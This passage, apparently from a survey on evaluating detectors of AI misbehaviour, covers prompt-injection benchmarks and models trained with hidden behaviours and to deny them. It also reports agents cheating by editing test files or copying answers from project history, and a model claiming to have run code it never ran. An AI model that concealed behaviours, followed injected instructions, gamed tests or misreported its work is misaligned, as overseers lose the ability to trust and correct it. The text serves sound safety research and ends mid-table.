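Even a complete taxonomy is a poor ground truth if the labels on individual trajectories are wrong. Pitre and colleagues had the same annotators label the 200 trajectories with the taxonomy in view. Agreement on specific labels was 0.73, measured as the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number either used. The automatic labels had an F1 of 0.84 against the final human labels. That is accurate enough to compare how common different failures are, but a detector tested against these labels could have a correct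 detection scored as an error.

Some labels are less stable. For a separate set of 304 debates, Pitre and colleagues had a language model mark premature consensus, where agents agree before anyone has checked the answer. Two runs with nearly identical definitions agreed on whether it occurred in 81.2% of debates, a kappa of 0.62. When both runs found premature consensus, they placed its start in the same round 80.6% of the time. A detector that has to predict the starting round would therefore be scored against labels with errors in both whether premature consensus occurred and when it began.

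Liu, Tan and colleagues audited labels assigned by rules instead of by readers. Their program checks each failed episode against seven failure types in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. For example, it labels an episode that runs out of turns as "livelock", even if the episode also fits a later type.

For the audit, they sampled 150 failed episodes and removed the automatic labels, the model's identity and the flags the program had used. Three language models then each chose one of the seven types for every episode. At least two models agreed on 88% of the episodes. Among the episodes that had such a majority and an automatic label from one of five types, the label matched the majority's choice 77% of the time.

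The other two types were broken transactions and "rejected and stuck", in which an agent makes a call that the tools don't allow and never recovers. They made up 45 of the 150 automatic labels, but no labeller chose either. The program defines both by flags that the researchers had removed, so the labellers lacked the information they needed.

The 77% therefore leaves out nearly a third of the labels. If those 45 episodes counted as disagreements, the match across all 150 would be between 45% and 54%. That range would underrate the rules, which used better information than the labellers had. The labellers were also three models, with no humans among them, and the models could share a mistake. Liu, Tan and colleagues sensibly use the labels to compare overall patterns of failure, not to interpret single episodes.

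The missing flags also make detectors harder to test. A detector that reads only the trajectory cannot recover a label that depends on information the trajectory lacks. An evaluator should check that the trajectory contains the necessary information before counting a missed label as the detector's error.

Labels can also depend on what the annotator already knows. Pitre and colleagues had a model check 500 successful debates for errors without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35% each. Keeping to a wrong interpretation after a correction differed most, occurring in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

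The labelling instructions may explain part of such differences. The model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed and had to explain why, while the model that labelled the successes only had to list errors and support them with quotations. This can raise the measured error rate in either group. Communication errors, for example, were more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor problems labelled under the outcome-blind instructions, and they interpret only the large gaps.

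### Inserting errors into good trajectories

Altering a trajectory avoids the question of where the error is, because the evaluator put it there. *TrajAD* is a detector trained and tested on such data by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*. They began with 34,436 expert trajectories that a model had checked for sound reasoning, and altered them as follows:

1. Choose a step, preferably from the middle of the trajectory.
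2. Change the reasoning, the action or the conditions at that step.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the trajectory so that it follows from the change.
4. Record the changed step as the location of the error.

The changes produce three types of anomaly. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool. In an inefficient trajectory, it loops or takes a detour but still finishes the task. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on after the task has become impossible or is complete.

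Rewriting the later steps makes the trajectory more realistic. If an agent searches for the wrong customer at step 3, its later steps should use that customer's records. An evaluator who changed only step 3 would leave an obvious mismatch with step 4, which a detector could flag without identifying the error itself.

The procedure produced 31,742 anomalous trajectories, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of them and with the labelled location in 94.5%. This is good evidence that the labels describe the inserted errors correctly, but it doesn't show whether agents make such errors in practice.

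Before training, the small language model Qwen3-4B distinguished altered from normal trajectories with an F1 of 70.4%. Training on the altered data raised this to 81.8%. The share of errors for which it correctly identified both the step and the content rose from 5.5% to 53.8%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues required models to identify the error as well as its location, because models in early tests had scored about 71.5% on location, often by guessing the step without identifying what was wrong. The preference for inserting errors in middle steps may have made the location easier to guess. Any regular pattern in how evaluators insert errors lets a detector guess in a similar way.

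They also trained a version without any household tasks, then tested it on household tasks. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a model trained on all the tasks, although it located fewer errors (38.3% against 52.5%). The skill therefore transfers to new tasks. But the household errors were of the same three types as the training errors and were produced by the same procedure, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to new kinds of error.

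### Do the results hold for natural failures?

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested one detector on both inserted errors and logged failures. The detector learns only from successful trajectories. It gives a trajectory a high anomaly score if it reconstructs the sequence of steps poorly from a compressed version, or if the steps don't suit the task.

For the synthetic test, GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into good trajectories. In one example, the original plan for a telephone customer was to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business line. GPT-5 added steps to search for new apps and check for tower maintenance.

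| Test data | Source of the anomalies | Normal trajectories | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo and AgentAlign | Steps inserted by GPT-5 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| RAS-Eval | Attacks in a security benchmark | None | Not measured | 0.86 |
| Who&When | Logged failures | None | Not measured | 0.92 |

Recall on Who&When is about the same as on the synthetic data, but this is weak evidence for the validity of synthetic tests because Who&When has no normal trajectories. A program that flags everything would get a recall of 1.00. Two language models that Advani used as judges did reach 1.00, and the test cannot show whether they recognised the failures or tend to flag such logs whether or not they contain one.

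The detector might also flag the logs because of their format rather than their failures, since it was trained on trajectories from two other collections. Their length may contribute too. Advani found that the detector was less precise on trajectories of more than ten steps, because it reconstructs long sequences poorly even when they are valid. Testing it on normal logs from the same multi-agent systems would show whether it detects the failures or only these other differences.

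Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe RAS-Eval as a set of 3,802 attack tasks run with real tools, although Advani presents its trajectories as real-world failures. That leaves the 184 Who&When logs as the only records of failures that were not caused deliberately. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity.

Precision would also be much lower on ordinary traffic, where anomalies are rarer. If 1% of the traffic were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 0.94 to about 0.16.

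The gap between synthetic and natural data is larger for locating errors. *TrajAD* scored 53.8% on altered trajectories, while the best method on Who&When scored 14.2%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because *TrajAD* trained on thousands of examples of the errors it had to find and the methods on Who&When did not. *TrajAD* was tested only on synthetic anomalies, so it is unknown how much of its advantage would remain on natural ones. Chirkova and colleagues found much lower scores on human groupings than on synthetic ones, which is a reason to expect a drop.

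### Hard negatives

Inserted errors are easier to detect if the normal trajectories contain nothing suspicious. A detector could then learn to treat any mention of a password or an unexpected payment as a sign of an error. Evaluators can prevent this by adding hard negatives, which are normal cases that look like anomalies.

AgentDrift, by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, is a benchmark for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories of agents working with email, banking, the web, code and medical records. In 5,536 of them, the agent follows the hidden instructions. In another 1,500, the agent notices the attack and refuses, which tests whether a detector can distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. A further 1,500 are hard negatives, and the remaining 4,000 are ordinary.

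In one hard negative, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread for colleagues. The thread includes a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both look like signs of an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company, the recipients are colleagues, and every action serves the user's request. Recognising that nothing is wrong requires comparing the record with the task and the list of contacts.

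Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to screen the generated trajectories and found that it misjudged the hard negatives. They concluded that the model was an unreliable check on security labels, and reviewed 1,200 trajectories by hand. Their finding suggests that cleaning a benchmark by removing cases where a model judge's verdict differs from the label could remove the hardest normal cases and make every detector look better.

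A simple classifier based on surface features, such as email addresses outside the user's organisation, caught 55.4% of the successful attacks. It caught 88.0% of those in which every step after the injection served the attacker, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent followed the attacker for a step or two and then recovered. It also flagged refused attacks at nearly twice the rate of ordinary trajectories, so it was partly detecting the presence of an attack, not only its success.

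The benchmark has its own accidental shortcut. Each trajectory has a fictional user with a name, an employer and contacts. In four of the five domains, most of these users appear in only one category of trajectory because of the way the generation jobs ran. A detector could therefore learn to treat certain names as signs of an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured this leak and warn anyone using the benchmark to control for it.

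### When normal variation hides an error

A planted error can also be impossible to find. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sets of business documents and gave them to an AI system that performs an audit procedure, looking for debts and later events that a company's accounts should have included. They used 120 sets of documents, with five kinds of error at four levels of difficulty, and ran the system 220 times. Its monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones.

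The system was at an early stage, and its parts did not yet work together properly. Boston and colleagues conclude that these defects masked the planted errors.

The simpler one is noise. Suppose a monitor gives each run a quality score, and a planted error lowers the score by 5 points on average. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the monitor's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(5 / (σ√2))

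where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Boston and colleagues' monitors flag most measurements that lie more than two standard deviations from the average in the bad direction, which would happen to about 2.3% of clean runs. The table applies this rule to the example.

| Standard deviation of clean scores | AUROC | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.96 | 69% |
| 10 points | 0.64 | 7% |
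| 20 points | 0.57 | 4% |

The error has the same effect in each row. Only the variation among clean runs changes, and that is enough to make a good detector hardly better than chance. Agents' runs vary a great deal even when nothing is wrong, because tasks differ in difficulty and a model may solve the same task in several ways.

The other way is that an existing defect affects every run. If a system never reads invoice totals correctly, planting a wrong total may make no difference to its output. Scores can then be very stable and still carry no information about the error. Some of Boston and colleagues' results look like this. The output of the monitors that compare documents within a run had a standard deviation between runs of only 2% of the average, compared with 125% for the monitors that compare whole runs.

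Small comparison groups also make bad documents harder to detect. The monitors within a run compare each document with a group of about ten that includes the document itself, so a bad document increases the standard deviation used to judge it. If two documents out of ten are equally bad and the other eight are identical, both bad ones lie 1.90 standard deviations from the average, however bad they are, so neither reaches the threshold of 2. For comparisons between runs, Boston and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the run being judged out of the average and the standard deviation.

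The negative result comes from one unfinished system with artificial documents, and a better monitor might have found a difference. Boston and colleagues recommend repairing the defects that affect every run before trying to detect individual errors. An evaluator who plants errors can also run the system several times on the same clean documents to learn how large an effect must be for any monitor to notice it. Without these repeat runs, a low detection rate may reflect the system's normal variation as much as the quality of the detector.

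## Behaviours deliberately trained into language models

Some faults of a language model are general tendencies, such as flattering users, that no single conversation shows clearly. If a model slightly favours one country's interests when it discusses foreign policy, two people may read the same answers and disagree about whether it is biased. Evaluators avoid this problem by training a chosen behaviour into a model, much as others plant weak spots in image classifiers, so that they know what a tester should find even when the behaviour is subtle. Researchers call these models "model organisms".

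A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Train a model on examples or descriptions of the behaviour.
2. Check that the behaviour appears, by comparing the trained model with the original on prompts that should bring it out.
3. Hide the behaviour from the tester, which often includes training the model not to admit to it.
4. Compare the tester's conclusion with the behaviour that the evaluator implanted.

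The tester can be a person, a detector or another language model.

### Quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The model should answer as well as it can if the prompt mentions Alice or another name from her group, and follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob or another name from his. The training covered arithmetic and questions about cities, science and the sentiment of texts.

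Their detectors read the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a prompt. During training a detector sees only easy questions with Alice-like names. One version calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the activations on those questions, then gives a new prompt with activations x the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The test uses hard questions and names the detector has not seen, and Bob-like prompts count as the anomalies. Other versions used local outlier factor or measured how much each part of the network influenced the answer.

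| Task | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Logical inference from a text | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

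Llama's average over the ten tasks is 0.71, but this combines an average of 0.92 on the five arithmetic tasks with 0.50 on the other five, so it isn't representative of any of the tasks. The overall average also depends on the mix of tasks, and if only one in ten were arithmetic, the same detectors would average about 0.54.

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, inference and science tasks, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their table of results by task still includes them. On the population task, the right answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones, which makes both the 0.909 and the 0.494 difficult to interpret. Llama did learn the behaviour on the sentiment task, but the detectors still did little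 better than chance.

To check whether a model had learned its quirk, the researchers asked each question with both kinds of name and measured how much the model's preferred answer changed. On modular addition, Mistral's answers hardly changed, but the detectors' mean AUROC was 0.878, so they must have picked up some other difference between the prompts, perhaps the names themselves. The detectors were also about as good at flagging Bob-like prompts when both characters would give the same answer as when their answers would differ. With local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.841 when the answers matched and 0.807 when they differed. This suggests that the detectors mostly detected the setting in which the model might use the faulty rule, and that they would be less useful if the same fault appeared without such a cue.

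An earlier version of the data made this shortcut even easier, because every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the scores of the detector they compared fell or stayed level on every task but one.

### AuditBench

A detector of quirky models has to flag individual prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task, where an investigator has to work out what is wrong with a model as a whole. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

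The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour without demonstrating it, reporting that researchers had observed it in this model.

Many of the models then confessed to their behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the researchers told another model to act as if it had the behaviour, collected its confessions, and used them to train the target models in one of two ways. The first used only replies rewritten to reveal nothing. The second, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its models confessed less often. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions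 gave 56 models.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, sometimes using an extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if a classifier judges that any of them describes the implanted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The table shows the three best tools and two that made results worse.

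| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts that the target continues | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words are chosen for the target | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies steered towards honesty by changing the activations | 22.3% |

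For the three best tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, the same techniques gave success rates of about 35%, no better than chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right guess. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, found features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. But with a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

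How a model was trained mattered as much to the investigator's success as which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the latter models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

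The best tool, text continuation, gets its lead almost entirely from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. All four groups have 14 models, so its average on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the way the document-trained models learned. After training on 40,000 documents about its own misbehaviour, a model is likely to produce similar text when it continues a document. It would have no such documents to reproduce if it had developed a bad behaviour through ordinary training.

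Every model in the suite has an implanted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model without any. An investigator gets ten guesses and succeeds if any is right, so one that knew the 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would succeed 71% of the time, a higher rate than any tool achieved. This matters for later users of the benchmark because the list of behaviours is public and a newer investigator may have seen it in training. An investigator also gets no credit for reporting faults that the original Llama model already had, as with unplanted weak spots in image classifiers.

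### Checking that the behaviour is there

These scores rely on each model doing what its documentation says. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with 50 scenarios per model, and every model showed its documented behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. The test is weak because even a small increase counts as a pass.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher one before using AuditBench to test a method of their own. They screened 13 models from a second AuditBench series, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and registered two criteria in advance:

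- On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, the model shows it more than 50% of the time.
- The model's rate exceeds that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were supposed to defer to users' mistakes, flatter users, promote themselves, favour Russia's interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, and slip messages about AI welfare into synthetic data.

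If a tester misses one of these six behaviours, the ground truth may be wrong. A tester that identifies all seven of the behaviours that passed and none of the others scores 7 out of 13, or 54%, but it may have found everything there was to find. The opposite error is possible with document-trained models. A tester could read about a behaviour in text that the model reproduces from its training, and get credit for finding it even if the model hardly ever behaves that way.

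Failing the criteria doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. A model that slanted 30% of its foreign policy answers towards Russia, when the original slanted none, would fail the first criterion and still be a serious problem. The result also depends on Kane and colleagues' choice of prompts and on a language model's judgement of the replies, and it does not directly apply to the 56 Llama models. It does show that evaluators should publish a measured rate for each behaviour alongside its description, so that readers can tell whether a detector missed the behaviour or the model never had it. Kane and colleagues dropped the weak cases, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because subtle behaviours are the most likely to be dropped.

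Some tests need to establish what a model believes as well as how it behaves. On a common definition, a model that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes the opposite. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial.

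They therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model's hidden belief is that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no.

Lie detectors that had done well on models merely instructed to lie did badly on these models. For detectors based on activations or word probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, and chance is 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to their own procedure, which had favoured models whose beliefs show in their reasoning.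 Proving that a model holds a hidden belief requires some way of detecting it, so a test with verified beliefs can only include beliefs that some method can already find.

### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that implanting a behaviour may leave traces that a natural one would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the implanted behaviour, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

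δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training)

Here hⱼ is the vector of activations at token j in a middle layer. The researchers could translate this difference into words that revealed the topic of the training. It should carry little information about the topic if the training had changed only how the model responds to relevant prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "culinary". An investigating agent with this information did more than twice as well at naming the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

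Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, learning to favour one subject all the time because every training example is about it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the model learn the behaviour less well. A company's general training covers thousands of subjects, so an unwanted behaviour learned there may leave no comparable trace.

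Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven methods to implant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into part of the data from the model's original post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and ran that stage again.

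Models made this way were often harder to read from their activations than models trained on the quirk afterwards. Training a fresh model on the answers of a model with the quirk usually hid the quirk much better still. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk, the model and the tool, so a correction worked out for one set of models can't simply be applied to another. These results support the objection, although even the most realistic models contain a quirk that was deliberately trained in.

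Implanting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of those models and found that several had lost some of their general ability. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, revealed quirks better in models that had kept more of this ability, with a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Poor results on a model that has lost ability may therefore underestimate how well a tool would do on one that hasn't.

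Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism keeps its abilities and writes and computes much like the original, as well as showing the behaviour. To repair a damaged one, they average its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

The behaviour is strongest when q is 1. Lowering q restores the model's abilities but weakens the behaviour. Careful training can also limit the damage in the first place. Using the same set of tests, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that its models kept almost all of their capabilities, and that their preferences lost some coherence, but much less than those of earlier model organisms.

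The usual reply to the objection is that no other test comes with known answers. Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody has real examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its aims. Researchers do have examples of natural behaviours that people discovered and later confirmed, but these examples leave out any behaviour that everyone missed, so researchers can't use them to measure what share of hidden behaviours a tool finds.

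This is a good reason to keep using implanted behaviours, but a success rate of 58% on AuditBench is still not an estimate of the chance of finding a natural fault. Even the ranking of tools is uncertain, since the tool that did best on document-trained models had little advantage on models trained in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

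Few studies directly compare implanted and natural cases. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) does so for agents that operate a computer. Its detector caught 72.5% of the harmful or irrelevant actions in trajectories that the researchers synthesised and 66.5% of those in trajectories they collected. The six-point gap is reassuring, but it concerns visible actions in an agent's records, not the traces that training leaves in a model's activations.

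Kane and colleagues tried one method on both kinds of hidden behaviour. They briefly trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a small fraction of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. To measure this, they divided the behaviour's score after the limited training by its score after training all the adjustable weights, so a value near 1 means the limited training was almost as effective.

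The method told the original Qwen3-14B apart from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening. It also worked on two behaviours that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after repeated failures. With 5% of the weights, its ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for two unrelated behaviours, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds. Gemma showed some distress before any training, which raises its ratio, but subtracting the starting score from both figures still gives about 0.83. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Its ratio was 0.64 for such claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

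This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on implanted behaviours can work on natural ones. But other researchers had already found both natural behaviours, one of them through a large automated search for prompts. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method needs examples of the behaviour it is looking for, so it can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects.

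## Judging a system by review effort, confirmed discoveries and audits of what it missed

Most labelled tests contain a far higher share of true cases than ordinary data. In the AgentDrift benchmark, for example, 44% of the trajectories contain a successful attack. A detector can have the same recall at any prevalence, but the share of a reviewer's time spent on false alarms depends largely on how common true cases are.

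### What prevalence does to a good score

Suppose a detector flags 90% of true cases and 5% of normal records. The last row of the table shows a better detector that flags only 0.1% of normal records.

| Data | False positive rate | True cases flagged | Normal records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, 500 true cases | 5% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 records, 100 true cases | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
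| 1,000,000 records, 100 true cases | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

At a minute per record, reading the alerts in the second row takes about 835 hours and finds 90 cases. Reading those in the third row takes about 18 hours.

Precision at k reveals the problem. Nearly all of the 100 highest-scoring records in the small dataset are true cases, compared with about 20 in the large one. AUPRC also falls when true cases become rarer. Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC do not reveal the problem. If the scores of normal and true cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, the first detector has an AUROC of about 0.98 on both datasets.

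Finding 20 true cases in 100 records is still a good result for a reviewer, and far better than a precision of 0.18% suggests. A detector can therefore help reviewers decide what to read first even when it is useless as an alarm.

Röchner and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are a serious problem, as in network intrusion, and AUROC where the main risk is missing a case, as in medical diagnosis. The advice on AUROC works only if someone can deal with the alerts. A hospital that cannot follow up 50,000 false alarms will miss cases even if its detector has a high AUROC.

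### How Hodoscope orders actions for review

Zhong and colleagues reject precision and recall as measures of their tool, Hodoscope, because it doesn't classify anything. It picks out actions by AI agents for a reviewer to read, and the reviewer decides whether any are misbehaviour. They measure effort by the rank of the first confirmed case, which is the number of actions the reviewer reads, in Hodoscope's order, up to and including the first misbehaviour.

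Hodoscope needs at least two groups of trajectories to compare, such as different models on the same benchmark or one model on two versions of a task. It works as follows:

1. Split each trajectory into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out the names of files and libraries.
2. Turn each summary into a vector and place it on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions lie close together.
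3. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map.
4. Subtract the average density of the other groups.

The result for group g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f_h(p) over all other groups h

where f is a group's estimated density. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.07 at a point where the actions consist of reading a project's version history. The difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, so the map highlights that point for a reviewer looking at that model. If all three models had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero.

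The suggested order starts with the action that has the largest difference. It then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many similar ones.

The summaries matter because raw actions tend to group by project instead of by behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues left the summaries out, the first confirmed case on one dataset moved from rank 3 to rank 31. The quality of the models that write and compare the summaries mattered little. With older and weaker models, the first confirmed case ranked between 2 and 4 on the three datasets.

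### How much reading it saved

The experiments covered more than 63,000 actions from three sources. Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The third source is a set of attempts by the model iQuest-Coder to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software projects. The table gives the average rank of the first confirmed case over ten runs.

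| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions that fit no cluster from the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that count as misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. A reviewer reading actions in random order would need to read roughly one divided by the share of misbehaviour to find a hit (1/0.033 is about 30). On Commit0, about one action in six was a hit, so there was little reading to save.

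Comparing groups is the tool's central idea, but it made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two datasets, a reviewer who started with the target group's most common kinds of action would have done about as well.

The ranks also leave out part of the search because they include only actions from the group where the misbehaviour occurred, such as those of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on Commit0. That dataset has 15 models, and a reviewer who didn't know which one to suspect would also have to read other models' actions.

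The measure still depends on known misbehaviour, because a program identified hits using fixed rules. On ImpossibleBench a hit was any edit to a test file, and on the other two datasets it was any use of commands that reveal old versions of the code. Someone must know about a type of misbehaviour to write a rule for it, and on Commit0 that knowledge came from Hodoscope itself. Cheating that both the tool and the researchers missed has no rule, so it cannot make the ranks worse. The rules could also make the tool look slightly too slow, since they don't cover subtler cheating that a reviewer might notice earlier.

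For a low rank to be useful, the reviewer must also recognise the action as misbehaviour. Programmers look at a project's history all the time, so a command that does this may seem harmless until the reviewer sees what the agent copied. In the human study of slice discovery, people often drew false conclusions even from coherent groups of errors.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to two kinds of misbehaviour. The first is misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, because the densities cancel out. A different comparison, such as the same model on another benchmark, may help, but only if the behaviour is less common there. The second is misbehaviour that occurs in a single trajectory, which may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Many distinctive clusters are also harmless, because two models can debug in different ways.

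### Confirming a discovery by removing its cause

If a discovery is real, removing its supposed cause should change the system's behaviour. This test requires no prior label, so it can confirm faults that nobody had listed in advance.

Zhong and colleagues did this with a flaw they found in Commit0. The benchmark's designers had deleted code from each project but left the old versions in the project's history, where an agent could find the original and copy it. Hodoscope's map showed a cluster of history commands distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers reported the flaw to the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and tested the models again.

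| Model | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took longer after the fix, 1,404 seconds instead of 376, as one would expect if it had been copying answers earlier. Together with the copied code in its trajectories, this is strong evidence that the flaw was real and had inflated its score.

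The evidence for the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while the others each lost two, which could happen between two runs of the same agent. The table includes only models that the flaw affected. Scores for models that never looked at the history would have shown how much results vary by chance.

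When the cause lies in a model's training, the equivalent test is to change the training data and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They studied a late stage of training in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

For each of a random sample of users' prompts, they calculated how the model's internal activations differed between its answers before and after this stage. They did the same for the rejected and preferred answers in each training pair. If the two differences point in the same direction, the training pair probably encouraged the change in behaviour. Grouping prompts and training pairs by this similarity produced clusters that people could inspect, including one of longer replies to greetings and another of bold headings.

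A third cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before this stage but now answered. Some of these requests included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with such an instruction, the trained model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. It almost never did so without the instruction.

To test the cause, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely they matched this behaviour. They then changed the top 30,000 and repeated the training stage. They used 30,000 random pairs as a comparison.

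| Change to the training data | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
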